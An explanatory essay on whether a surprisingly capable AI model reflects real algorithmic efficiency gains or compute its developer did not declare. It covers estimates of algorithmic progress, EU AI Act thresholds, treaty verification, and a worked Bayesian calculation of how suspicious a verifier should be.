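# Telling algorithmic innovation apart from hidden compute when an AI model beats expectations

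## What does it mean to ask whether a model had hidden compute?

Hidden compute is computing power that a developer or state used to train an AI model but did not declare, although a rule or agreement required it to. People usually suspect it when a model turns out better than they would expect from the developer's published figures for chips, training time and calculations. The developer may have found a more efficient way to train, or the figures may be wrong or incomplete. People have argued publicly about this over Chinese models from DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, to Kimi K3 in 2026. The answer would matter much more under an agreement that limited training, because a verifier (the body or state that checks whether declarations are true and complete) would have to act on it.

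### Compute and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and the two are easy to mix up. The amounts are hard to picture. The EU's AI Act has a legal threshold at 10^25 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would need about 640 years to do that much arithmetic at half its peak speed; ten thousand of them would need a little over three weeks. (The speed and the one-half come from worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).)

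A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate that calculation. They contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, count toward the compute. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its total parameter count is a poor guide to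 its training compute.

Developers also train in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful to people by tuning it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for solving problems correctly. How the compute divides between the two stages is mostly a trade secret. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) made what they call an educated guess that tuning Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, on example answers took about 1% of its pre-training compute. They put post-training at about 20% of total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering, and say they would not have foreseen this a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written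 by more than 100 independent experts, also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A declaration that covers only pre-training therefore leaves out more compute than it used to.

More compute has tended to make models more capable because a model with more parameters can represent finer patterns, more text gives it more examples to learn them from, and both require more arithmetic. The improvement is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it, called scaling laws, and use them to forecast how well a larger model will predict text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger runs predict text better. They also present the field's advances alongside an increase in training compute of eight orders of magnitude over a decade.

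More compute tends to improve performance, but the relationship is loose when performance means doing useful tasks rather than predicting text. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. There are exceptions among leading models too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. That can be explained without suspecting OpenAI of hiding compute.

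### Compute times efficiency

Methods improve as well as budgets. Epoch AI describes the effect with a graph. Plot capability against training compute for some older method and the result is a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, because it reaches each level of capability with several times less compute. Call that factor the efficiency gain. Then

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

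and capability depends on the product. A developer with a tenfold gain and a developer with ten times the chips end up in the same place.

The verifier can roughly estimate effective compute by testing the model and looking up how much compute earlier models needed to do equally well. It knows the training compute only because the developer declared it. The efficiency gain can't be observed, so the verifier has to calculate it by dividing effective compute by declared training compute. If the developer understates the training compute, the calculated gain will be too large.

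Suppose earlier models needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some level, and a new model reaches it with a declared 3 × 10^24. Dividing one by the other gives an *apparent* efficiency gain of 10. If the developer in truth used U times as much compute as it declared, then

apparent efficiency gain = real efficiency gain × U

From the observation, the verifier knows only that the real gain multiplied by U, the factor by which the declaration understates compute, is about 10. A real gain of 10 and an honest declaration (U = 1) fit this, as do a real gain of 2 and a declaration that understates compute fivefold (U = 5), and every other pair that multiplies to 10. The difference matters because in the fivefold case the true figure is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, while the declared figure is well under it. More testing of the model will make the estimate of 10 more precise but won't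 separate the two factors. To do that, the verifier needs evidence about how fast methods usually improve, about this developer's method, or about its chips.

The relation is a simplification in two ways. "Efficiency" includes data as well as algorithms, and Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. A developer could therefore make a large, real gain without a new algorithm. The lines on the graph also may not be parallel, so a method's advantage may differ between small and large scales.

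### Three questions under one name

A verifier who knew that U was greater than 1 would still not know what compute was missing. Arguments about whether a lab trained its model on the stated budget tend to conflate three questions.

*Was the final training run larger than the developer declared?* This is the narrowest of the questions and covers only the run that produces the released model. If so, the developer processed more tokens, trained a bigger model or ran its chips for longer than it declared.

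*Did the developer leave out other runs, experiments or synthetic data?* There is always a great deal outside the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of released models with total research spending on compute at three companies. Final runs came to 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models that never came out and the like. So the full research bill was somewhere between four and ten times the cost of the final runs, without anyone having lied. (These are shares of money. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the gap in actual arithmetic is probably smaller.)

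Whether any of that counts as *hidden* depends on what the rule required. The European Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out exploratory research, failed experiments and evaluations, but not the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Discarded samples count too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Erben and colleagues had proposed counting the compute for generated data when the data depends on the current state of the model in training, and leaving it out when another project could reuse the data. Two developers could each follow one of these rules honestly and report quite different totals for identical work.

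Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained on games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. A declaration that covered only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

Whether the developer used chips it had not declared is a question about hardware and where it is located. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of checking that known data centres account for their use from the task of checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Even a perfect inspection of the known data centres would not reveal whether hidden chips exist.

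Whether a model had hidden compute can depend on whether the question is about the final run, the total compute, or the chips. Suppose a developer declares a final run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP on 5,000 registered chips, and inspectors confirm from the records that the run was exactly that size. Before the run, though, the developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training text with another of its models, and did not report it. Under the Commission's rule the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the declared figure, so the declaration was false even though the final run was reported accurately. The inspectors still cannot tell whether there are undeclared chips, because the FLOP count would be the same whether the developer generated the text on the registered machines the month before or on a few thousand others in a building they have never visited. Even finding that building would not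 show that the text was generated there, since those chips might have spent the whole time answering customers' queries.

### Other reasons a model can surprise

A surprising result may involve neither a new training method nor a false declaration. There are at least three other candidates.

- Distillation: the developer trains its model on the outputs of another, stronger model, as with DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute.
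- More computation when the model answers: the developer lets the model generate long chains of intermediate steps before it replies, which raises its scores without adding to its training total.
- Training aimed at the benchmark: the developer tunes the model on material that closely resembles the test, so that the score rises much more than the general ability it is supposed to measure.

Distillation, computation at answer time and benchmark training each distort the verifier's calculation at a different point. Distillation produces a real efficiency gain because the new model needs less training compute, but part of the work took place inside somebody else's model. The Commission does not ask developers to count the compute that trained the parent model, so a distilled model can pass an honest audit with a surprisingly low figure. Computation at answer time distorts the comparison with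 earlier models if those had to reply at once. Benchmark training distorts the measurement of capability, which makes the apparent efficiency gain too high even before the verifier checks the compute.

That last effect can take little compute to produce. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after specialised tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to do well on the same test, though the bar there was higher, at 80%. A verifier that judged the small model by GSM8K alone would badly overestimate the compute behind it. A broad set of tests gives only partial protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-deployment tests in general often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

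### Who needs the answer

A treaty body would need to know the most. Baker and colleagues write about agreements between rival states, where restraint is risky for one side unless it can trust the other to show restraint too. One of their example rules limits the number of operations used to train a model. To enforce such a limit, a verifier has to answer all three questions, even when a state may be working hard to mislead it. Their proposals cover only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of AI chips over several months.

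A regulator applying the EU's AI Act has a somewhat easier job, because it can deal with a surprisingly strong model without first finding out how the model got that way. Under Article 51, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable and so to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, and may argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It still needs to know how much compute was used to decide whether a developer broke its duty to notify. To enforce such duties, the Commission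 has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is becoming harder to justify because, as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capability each year. This also makes verification difficult. Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the leading models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found in April that the Commission had not committed to any update, although tens of models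 were about to exceed the threshold.

The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note, and the officials who enforce these export controls want to know which chips a developer used and how it got them. A training limit instead concerns how much computation the developer did, on any chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP on smuggled chips would violate export controls but stay under a training cap of 10^25 FLOP, while a run of 10^26 FLOP on domestically made chips would exceed the cap without violating export controls. When officials accuse a lab of having more chips than it admits, they may be right, and the lab's FLOP figure may still be accurate.

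## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Researchers' central estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. At 3x a year, a developer who waits a year needs a third of the compute to build an equally capable model. The estimates differ partly because data is thin, but more because researchers measure different things and call them all "algorithmic progress", so a verifier can't just take the middle of the range.

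### How researchers measure the rate

The usual method starts from a fixed level of capability, such as a particular test score. The researcher lists the release date and training compute of every model that reached that level, then keeps only the models that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against release date gives the rate of decline.

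Here is an invented example. Four models reach the chosen score: one in January 2024 with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, one in July 2024 with 4 × 10^24, one in October 2024 with 6 × 10^24 and one in January 2025 with 10^24. The October model used more compute than the July one, so it drops out. The best line through the other three falls by 0.9 orders of magnitude over the year, and 10^0.9 is about 8, so the rate is 8x a year. Researchers often give a halving time instead, which here is four months. (A halving time of h months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/h).)

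Real data often have no more points than this, and when the points are close together in time, the method can produce nonsense. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year.

The alternative is to write an equation that relates capability, compute and time, and fit it to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but if the equation is wrong, the estimated rate will be wrong too.

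### The main estimates

The most quoted figure, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted such equations to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 2–6x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats that range, but the interval becomes much wider with updated data.

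In a later literature review for Epoch AI, lead author Anson Ho described a serious weakness in the study. Its equation assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might therefore be up to nine times slower.

Tests wear out, which is a separate problem. Models reach the top of most benchmarks within a year or two, too soon to measure a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

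score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a number for how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a capability number for every model, they could write

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability a given increase in compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If k is known, the yearly rise in b gives the rate.

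k is hard to estimate because labs that use more compute also tend to have better methods, and a simple fit across all models can't separate the two. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each). The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a year. Using k from Llama 2 alone would have given 4x, and from Llama 3.1 alone 20x, because a lower k means that less of the improvement came from compute and more from efficiency. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate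 rose to 9x.

The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of a dozen levels of the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute to date. The resulting rates varied widely. One level gave 2.1x a year, from two models released five weeks apart, and another gave about 30,000x. The median was 16x. An average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57x, which is rounded to 60x in the title.

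A commenter on the post objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result, since any model looks efficient compared with them. Scher reran the analysis without them and got the same median and a weighted average of 44x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections stood. Later models have been tuned more toward benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher expected a 20x fall over the coming year. The sceptical commenter also expected a large fall. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached an index score of 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the commenter forecast that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 13x less.

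The estimate at the other end comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026). Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, on many combinations of the published model recipes and public training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They then gave the models ten fairly easy question-answering tests. Compared with the oldest recipe and text, the newest together cut the compute needed for a given capability by 1.57x a year, or about fifteenfold over six years. Patel and Han expected a figure below 3x because some improvements help only in larger models and because they tested no improvements to the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens.

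| Estimate | What it covers | Rate a year | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, distilled ones excluded | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, including post-training and distillation | 16x or 60x | 2–200x around a guess of 20x |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Pre-training experiments at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x, measurement noise only |
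| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2–50x |

Ho adds that his guess might change from day to day, but he thinks the evidence supports "several times a year", partly because quite different approaches are all consistent with it. One simple check compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Working back from that difference suggests that the compute needed falls 2–5x a year.

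### Why the estimates differ

The MIRI figure is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly others reach a level with less compute after somebody has reached it first. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, know that the level is reachable, and may pick up the method. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. It's harder to define and to measure because it depends on how much compute last year's methods would have needed to reach this year's best result. Nobody has done that run, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

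The choice of benchmark can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they learned from its outputs. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute on six benchmarks. On four of them, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later releases, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. A model that is surprisingly good at mathematics is therefore less unusual than one that is surprisingly good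 at everything.

Some evidence supports the suspicion that much of this progress comes from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that recent models such as Qwen3 were trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text gave a 12.0x gain at their largest scale between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes gave 3.7x. Ho reaches a similar view. Progress of 10x a year implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out nearly six years apart, and he questions how models not so different in design could differ that much. He isn't sure that data can explain the difference either, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress.

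The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, and the others capture it poorly because published compute figures are lacking. Yet Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models, which work step by step as R1 does, improved on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH as much as they would have with about 10x more pre-training compute. All of the 2024 study's data predate that gain, which may be a one-off and comes partly from extra computation at answer time.

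All the observational estimates share another defect that matters for verification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares them to economists' measures of productivity, which count whatever growth remains after accounting for the inputs. Compute missing from the record therefore inflates a whole trend, just as it inflates the figure for a single model. If developers in the past left out the compute behind their synthetic data or understated their runs, the 3x or 16x estimate already includes that error. A verifier who uses these rates as a standard of honest progress is assuming that the earlier declarations were honest and complete.

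The price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark. That includes the effects of cheaper chips, price competition and smaller models that are cheap to run, so it doesn't measure how fast the compute needed falls. For openly released models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a fall of 3.2x a year after adjusting for hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues against reading this as confirmation of the 3x for training, since the 3.2x is about running a model, which distillation alone can make much cheaper.

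### Which rate for which state

The catch-up rate is the right one for a state that is behind, because its model reaches a level that somebody else passed months ago and should have needed less compute to get there. MIRI's median of 16x and Scher's guess of 20x are reasonable starting points. 60x is generous, and 3x would make honest followers look as if they were hiding compute. The rate depends on access, since it comes from a period when followers could query the best models and read about many of the methods. If the leading developers restrict their strongest models to internal use or selected customers, which Epoch AI lists as one of the limits on distillation, followers would have less to learn from and a slower rate would fit them better.

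A leading state has no model better than its own to learn from, so the frontier estimates of 3x to 10x apply to it. No earlier model has reached the same capability, so the verifier also has no record of how much compute that capability used to require. The verifier has to estimate the apparent efficiency gain by extrapolating from weaker models, and that estimate is subject to the full uncertainty about k.

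A fixed compute limit becomes less strict as the compute needed for a given capability falls. To stay equally strict for two years, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^24 if the compute needed falls 3x a year, and to 10^23 if it falls 10x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3x to 60x, warns that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that small, unmonitored clusters would be enough.

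### Do small runs gain as much as large ones?

All the rates above treat efficiency as a single multiplier that is the same for every size of run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that it varies with the size of the run. They tried to account for the 2024 estimate, which implies a gain of about 22,000x over 2012–2023, using known inventions. The inventions they tested in small experiments were together worth less than 10x. Adding other papers' estimates for inventions they hadn't tested brought the total to less than 100x.

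They then compared how performance improves with more compute for the LSTM, the standard language design before 2017, and for the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies nearly all current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain from switching to the Transformer is 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between model size and amount of data that is named after a DeepMind model, added 3.7x, and everything else added 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to around 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. In log terms, 88% of the total comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefit depends on the size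 of the run.

The measured rate depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a series of ever larger modern Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. The developer found nothing new and only bought more compute, which looks like algorithmic progress when the baseline is LSTMs.

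The numbers are uncertain, partly because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. The experiments also left out training data and post-training. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale looks sounder than the exact multipliers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding as conclusive and describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a developer with a fixed compute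 budget would eventually hit a ceiling, however good its researchers were.

A verifier shouldn't doubt an efficiency gain claimed for a declared run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP merely because the run is smaller than the frontier's. On the study's figures, gains do grow with scale. A decade of progress was worth perhaps 20x at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360x at about 10^22, so the gain slightly more than doubled, on average, with each tenfold increase in compute. But that is a comparison with LSTMs, and a verifier will be comparing one recent Transformer with another. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in how performance scales between a 2017-style Transformer and a modern one. A verifier should be slower to believe in a large gain from architecture, at any size, since most post-2017 changes were worth less than 2x each.

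Better data, by contrast, may help small models most. Patel and Han suspect that small models gain more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, while very large models do better with more text of lower average quality. Their experiment was too small to settle the question. If they're right, excellent data is a more believable explanation than a clever new design when a modest run beats expectations, and the verifier should ask to see the data.

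### What a lab with few chips can do

A developer with few declared chips may tell a verifier that algorithmic innovation explains its result. But developing new algorithms also takes compute. Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including ones inherited from their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

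The original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for dividing training across many machines took hardly any FLOP but ran on chips with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s.

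Among the innovations that used significant compute, FLOP use grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86–3.38x), and the speed of the hardware behind them grew 2.14x a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. Barnett found that capping total operations at the level of GPT-2's training run would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s.

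Barnett finds that about half of the innovations could have been developed under a GPT-2-sized compute cap, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For a verifier, a small number of declared chips is therefore weak evidence against a real invention. But the half that fits under the cap isn't a random sample, because most of DeepSeek's own innovations exceed it. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, and four of those five took between about 9 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP each, far above the cap. All five together took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still little by industry standards. A hundred H100s at half their peak speed could do that much computation in about four months.

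These figures understate how much compute the researchers used. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and the larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale. The figures also leave out innovations inside closed models. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would presumably have used it more carefully. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and a thousand H100s, so a claim to have invented something important on a few dozen chips will be harder to believe than it was in 2024.

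A lab can also get its methods from other people, as DeepSeek did for the other 12. Many Chinese developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asked whether labs in this position can make up the difference by innovating faster, copying, or learning from the leaders' models.

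Epoch AI doubts that the smaller labs can invent faster. Scarcity pushes them to try bold ways of saving compute, but most compute goes to experiments, and the leaders can run more of them and pay more for researchers. Smaller labs can copy successfully, sometimes quickly. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But the leaders copy as well, and by the time a follower finishes its own training run, they have made further advances.

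Distillation is the one way to save compute that clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. It also needs little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. But there are limits to how small the distilled model can be. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6%, one with 7 billion scores 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%.

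Epoch AI thinks labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't close the whole gap, though it doesn't rule it out, especially after a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 came close, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculates that o1 took about ten times as much.

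## How suspicious is a model that beats expectations?

A surprising model is evidence of hidden compute, but usually weak evidence. How weak depends on the size of the surprise, how fast methods normally improve, how much honest developers differ from one another, and how often developers make false declarations. A verifier can combine these in a short calculation to estimate the probability of hidden compute. But most of the inputs are guesses, and changing one of them can move the estimate for the same model from 47% to 4%.

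### From a score to an apparent gain

The verifier starts with a prediction. It takes the equation from Ho and colleagues, C = k log F + b (with a natural logarithm), puts in the declared compute as F and last year's quality of methods as b, and gets the capability that year-old methods would have produced with that much compute. It then runs the new model on a wide set of benchmarks, places it on the same scale and subtracts the prediction. The remainder is the capability gap. Capability rises by k for each unit of log F, so

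apparent efficiency gain = e^(capability gap / k)

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o (1.77) and the small reasoning model o1-mini (2.16) are 0.39 units apart. For a gap that size, the apparent gain is about 10x with their average k of 0.168, 7x with the k they estimated from Llama 2, and 26x with the k from Llama 3.1. A developer with the same model and the same declaration would therefore face a very different accusation depending on which k was used.

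A verifier that knows how much compute older models needed for the same capability can divide directly, without using k. If the model is ahead of all others, no older model has matched its capability, so the verifier has to use k.

Part of the apparent gain is a year of normal progress. The verifier can allow for that in the next step, as the example below does, or use today's b in the prediction so that the gap includes only the excess, but it must not do both.

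### From an apparent gain to a probability

All numbers in this example are assumptions. A new model matches year-old models that used 10 times its declared compute, so the apparent gain is 10x. The verifier compares two hypotheses, that the declaration is true and that the developer used 5 times the compute it declared. Before testing the model, the verifier gives the second hypothesis a 5% chance, called the prior. The updated chance after testing is called the posterior.

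Honest developers improve at different rates, so the verifier treats the base-10 logarithm of the apparent gain as normally distributed (a bell curve), centred on the logarithm of the normal gain, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, roughly two-thirds of honest models would come within a factor of 2.5 of the normal gain. If the normal gain is 3x, that range is 1.2x to 7.5x. For developers that used 5 times their declared compute, the whole curve shifts up by a factor of 5, to a centre of 15x.

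What matters is how high each curve is at 10x. The height of the second divided by the height of the first is called the likelihood ratio. Write g for the base-10 logarithm of the apparent gain, m for that of the normal gain, d for that of the understatement (here 5) and s for the standard deviation. Then

likelihood ratio = exp( d × (g − m − d/2) / s² )

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

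With normal progress at 3x a year, g = 1, m = 0.477, d = 0.699 and s = 0.4, the bracket is 0.173, the exponent is 0.76 and the likelihood ratio is 2.13. A prior of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 0.112, or a probability of about 10%. The surprise has about doubled the probability of hidden compute, but there is still about a 90% chance that the declaration is true.

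The same steps give the rest of the table. The three rates are among the central estimates of algorithmic progress, and 16x is the median for catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Normal progress a year | Typical apparent gain if compute was 5 times the declared figure | Gain at which suspicion neither rises nor falls | Posterior for a 10x gain | Posterior for a 30x gain |
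|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 6.7x | 10% | 47% |
| 6x | 30x | 13x | 3% | 19.5% |
| 16x | 80x | 36x | 0.5% | 4% |

A 10x gain raises suspicion in the first row and lowers it in the other two. The bracket in the formula is zero when the apparent gain equals the normal gain multiplied by the square root of the understatement, and the observation then fits both hypotheses equally well. If the normal gain is 3x a year, this break-even point is 3 × √5, or 6.7x, so a 10x gain raises suspicion. If the normal gain is 16x a year, a developer that had used five times its declared compute should have shown a gain of around 80x. A 10x gain is less than expected even from an honest developer, so it is evidence against hidden compute.

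A verifier that can't choose between the three rates can give each a one-third prior probability and apply Bayes' rule across all three. This gives a posterior of 10% for the 30x gain and 3.5% for the 10x gain. The verifier shouldn't just average the three separate posteriors, which gives nearly 24% for the 30x gain, because that ignores the evidence a 30x gain provides that progress is fast.

Assuming a different size of lie doesn't raise the probability of hidden compute much either. If normal progress is 3x, the understatement of compute that best fits a 10x gain is 3.3-fold, and even then the posterior probability is only 11%.

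The calculation also assumes that dishonest developers are as efficient as honest ones. I think this is its biggest weakness after the guesswork in its inputs.

A developer that has fallen behind has more reason to use undeclared chips. If its methods haven't improved in a year but it used three times its declared compute, its methods will appear to have become three times as efficient, which is the gain the verifier expects from an honest developer. A result that meets expectations therefore doesn't rule out hidden compute.

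### How widely honest models scatter

The standard deviation matters about as much as the rate. For a 10x gain when normal progress is 3x, the posterior would be 52% with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 7% with a standard deviation of 0.6. If honest developers all perform much alike, a model that stands out is hard to explain without hidden compute.

The 0.4 is an assumption because published studies measure scatter in benchmark scores, not in compute, but a rough conversion is possible. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted curves of score against compute on two broad tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, leaving out the larger models. It then used the curves to predict the scores of models with up to ten times more compute, with an average error of 6 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that each tenfold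 increase in compute raises scores by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, above 10^24 FLOP, and by about 17 points on the mathematics test MATH Level 5, where the trend is much noisier. At those slopes, an average error of 6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the logarithm of compute. This estimate combines different tests and mostly older models, so it shows only that 0.4 is the right order of magnitude and perhaps a little low.

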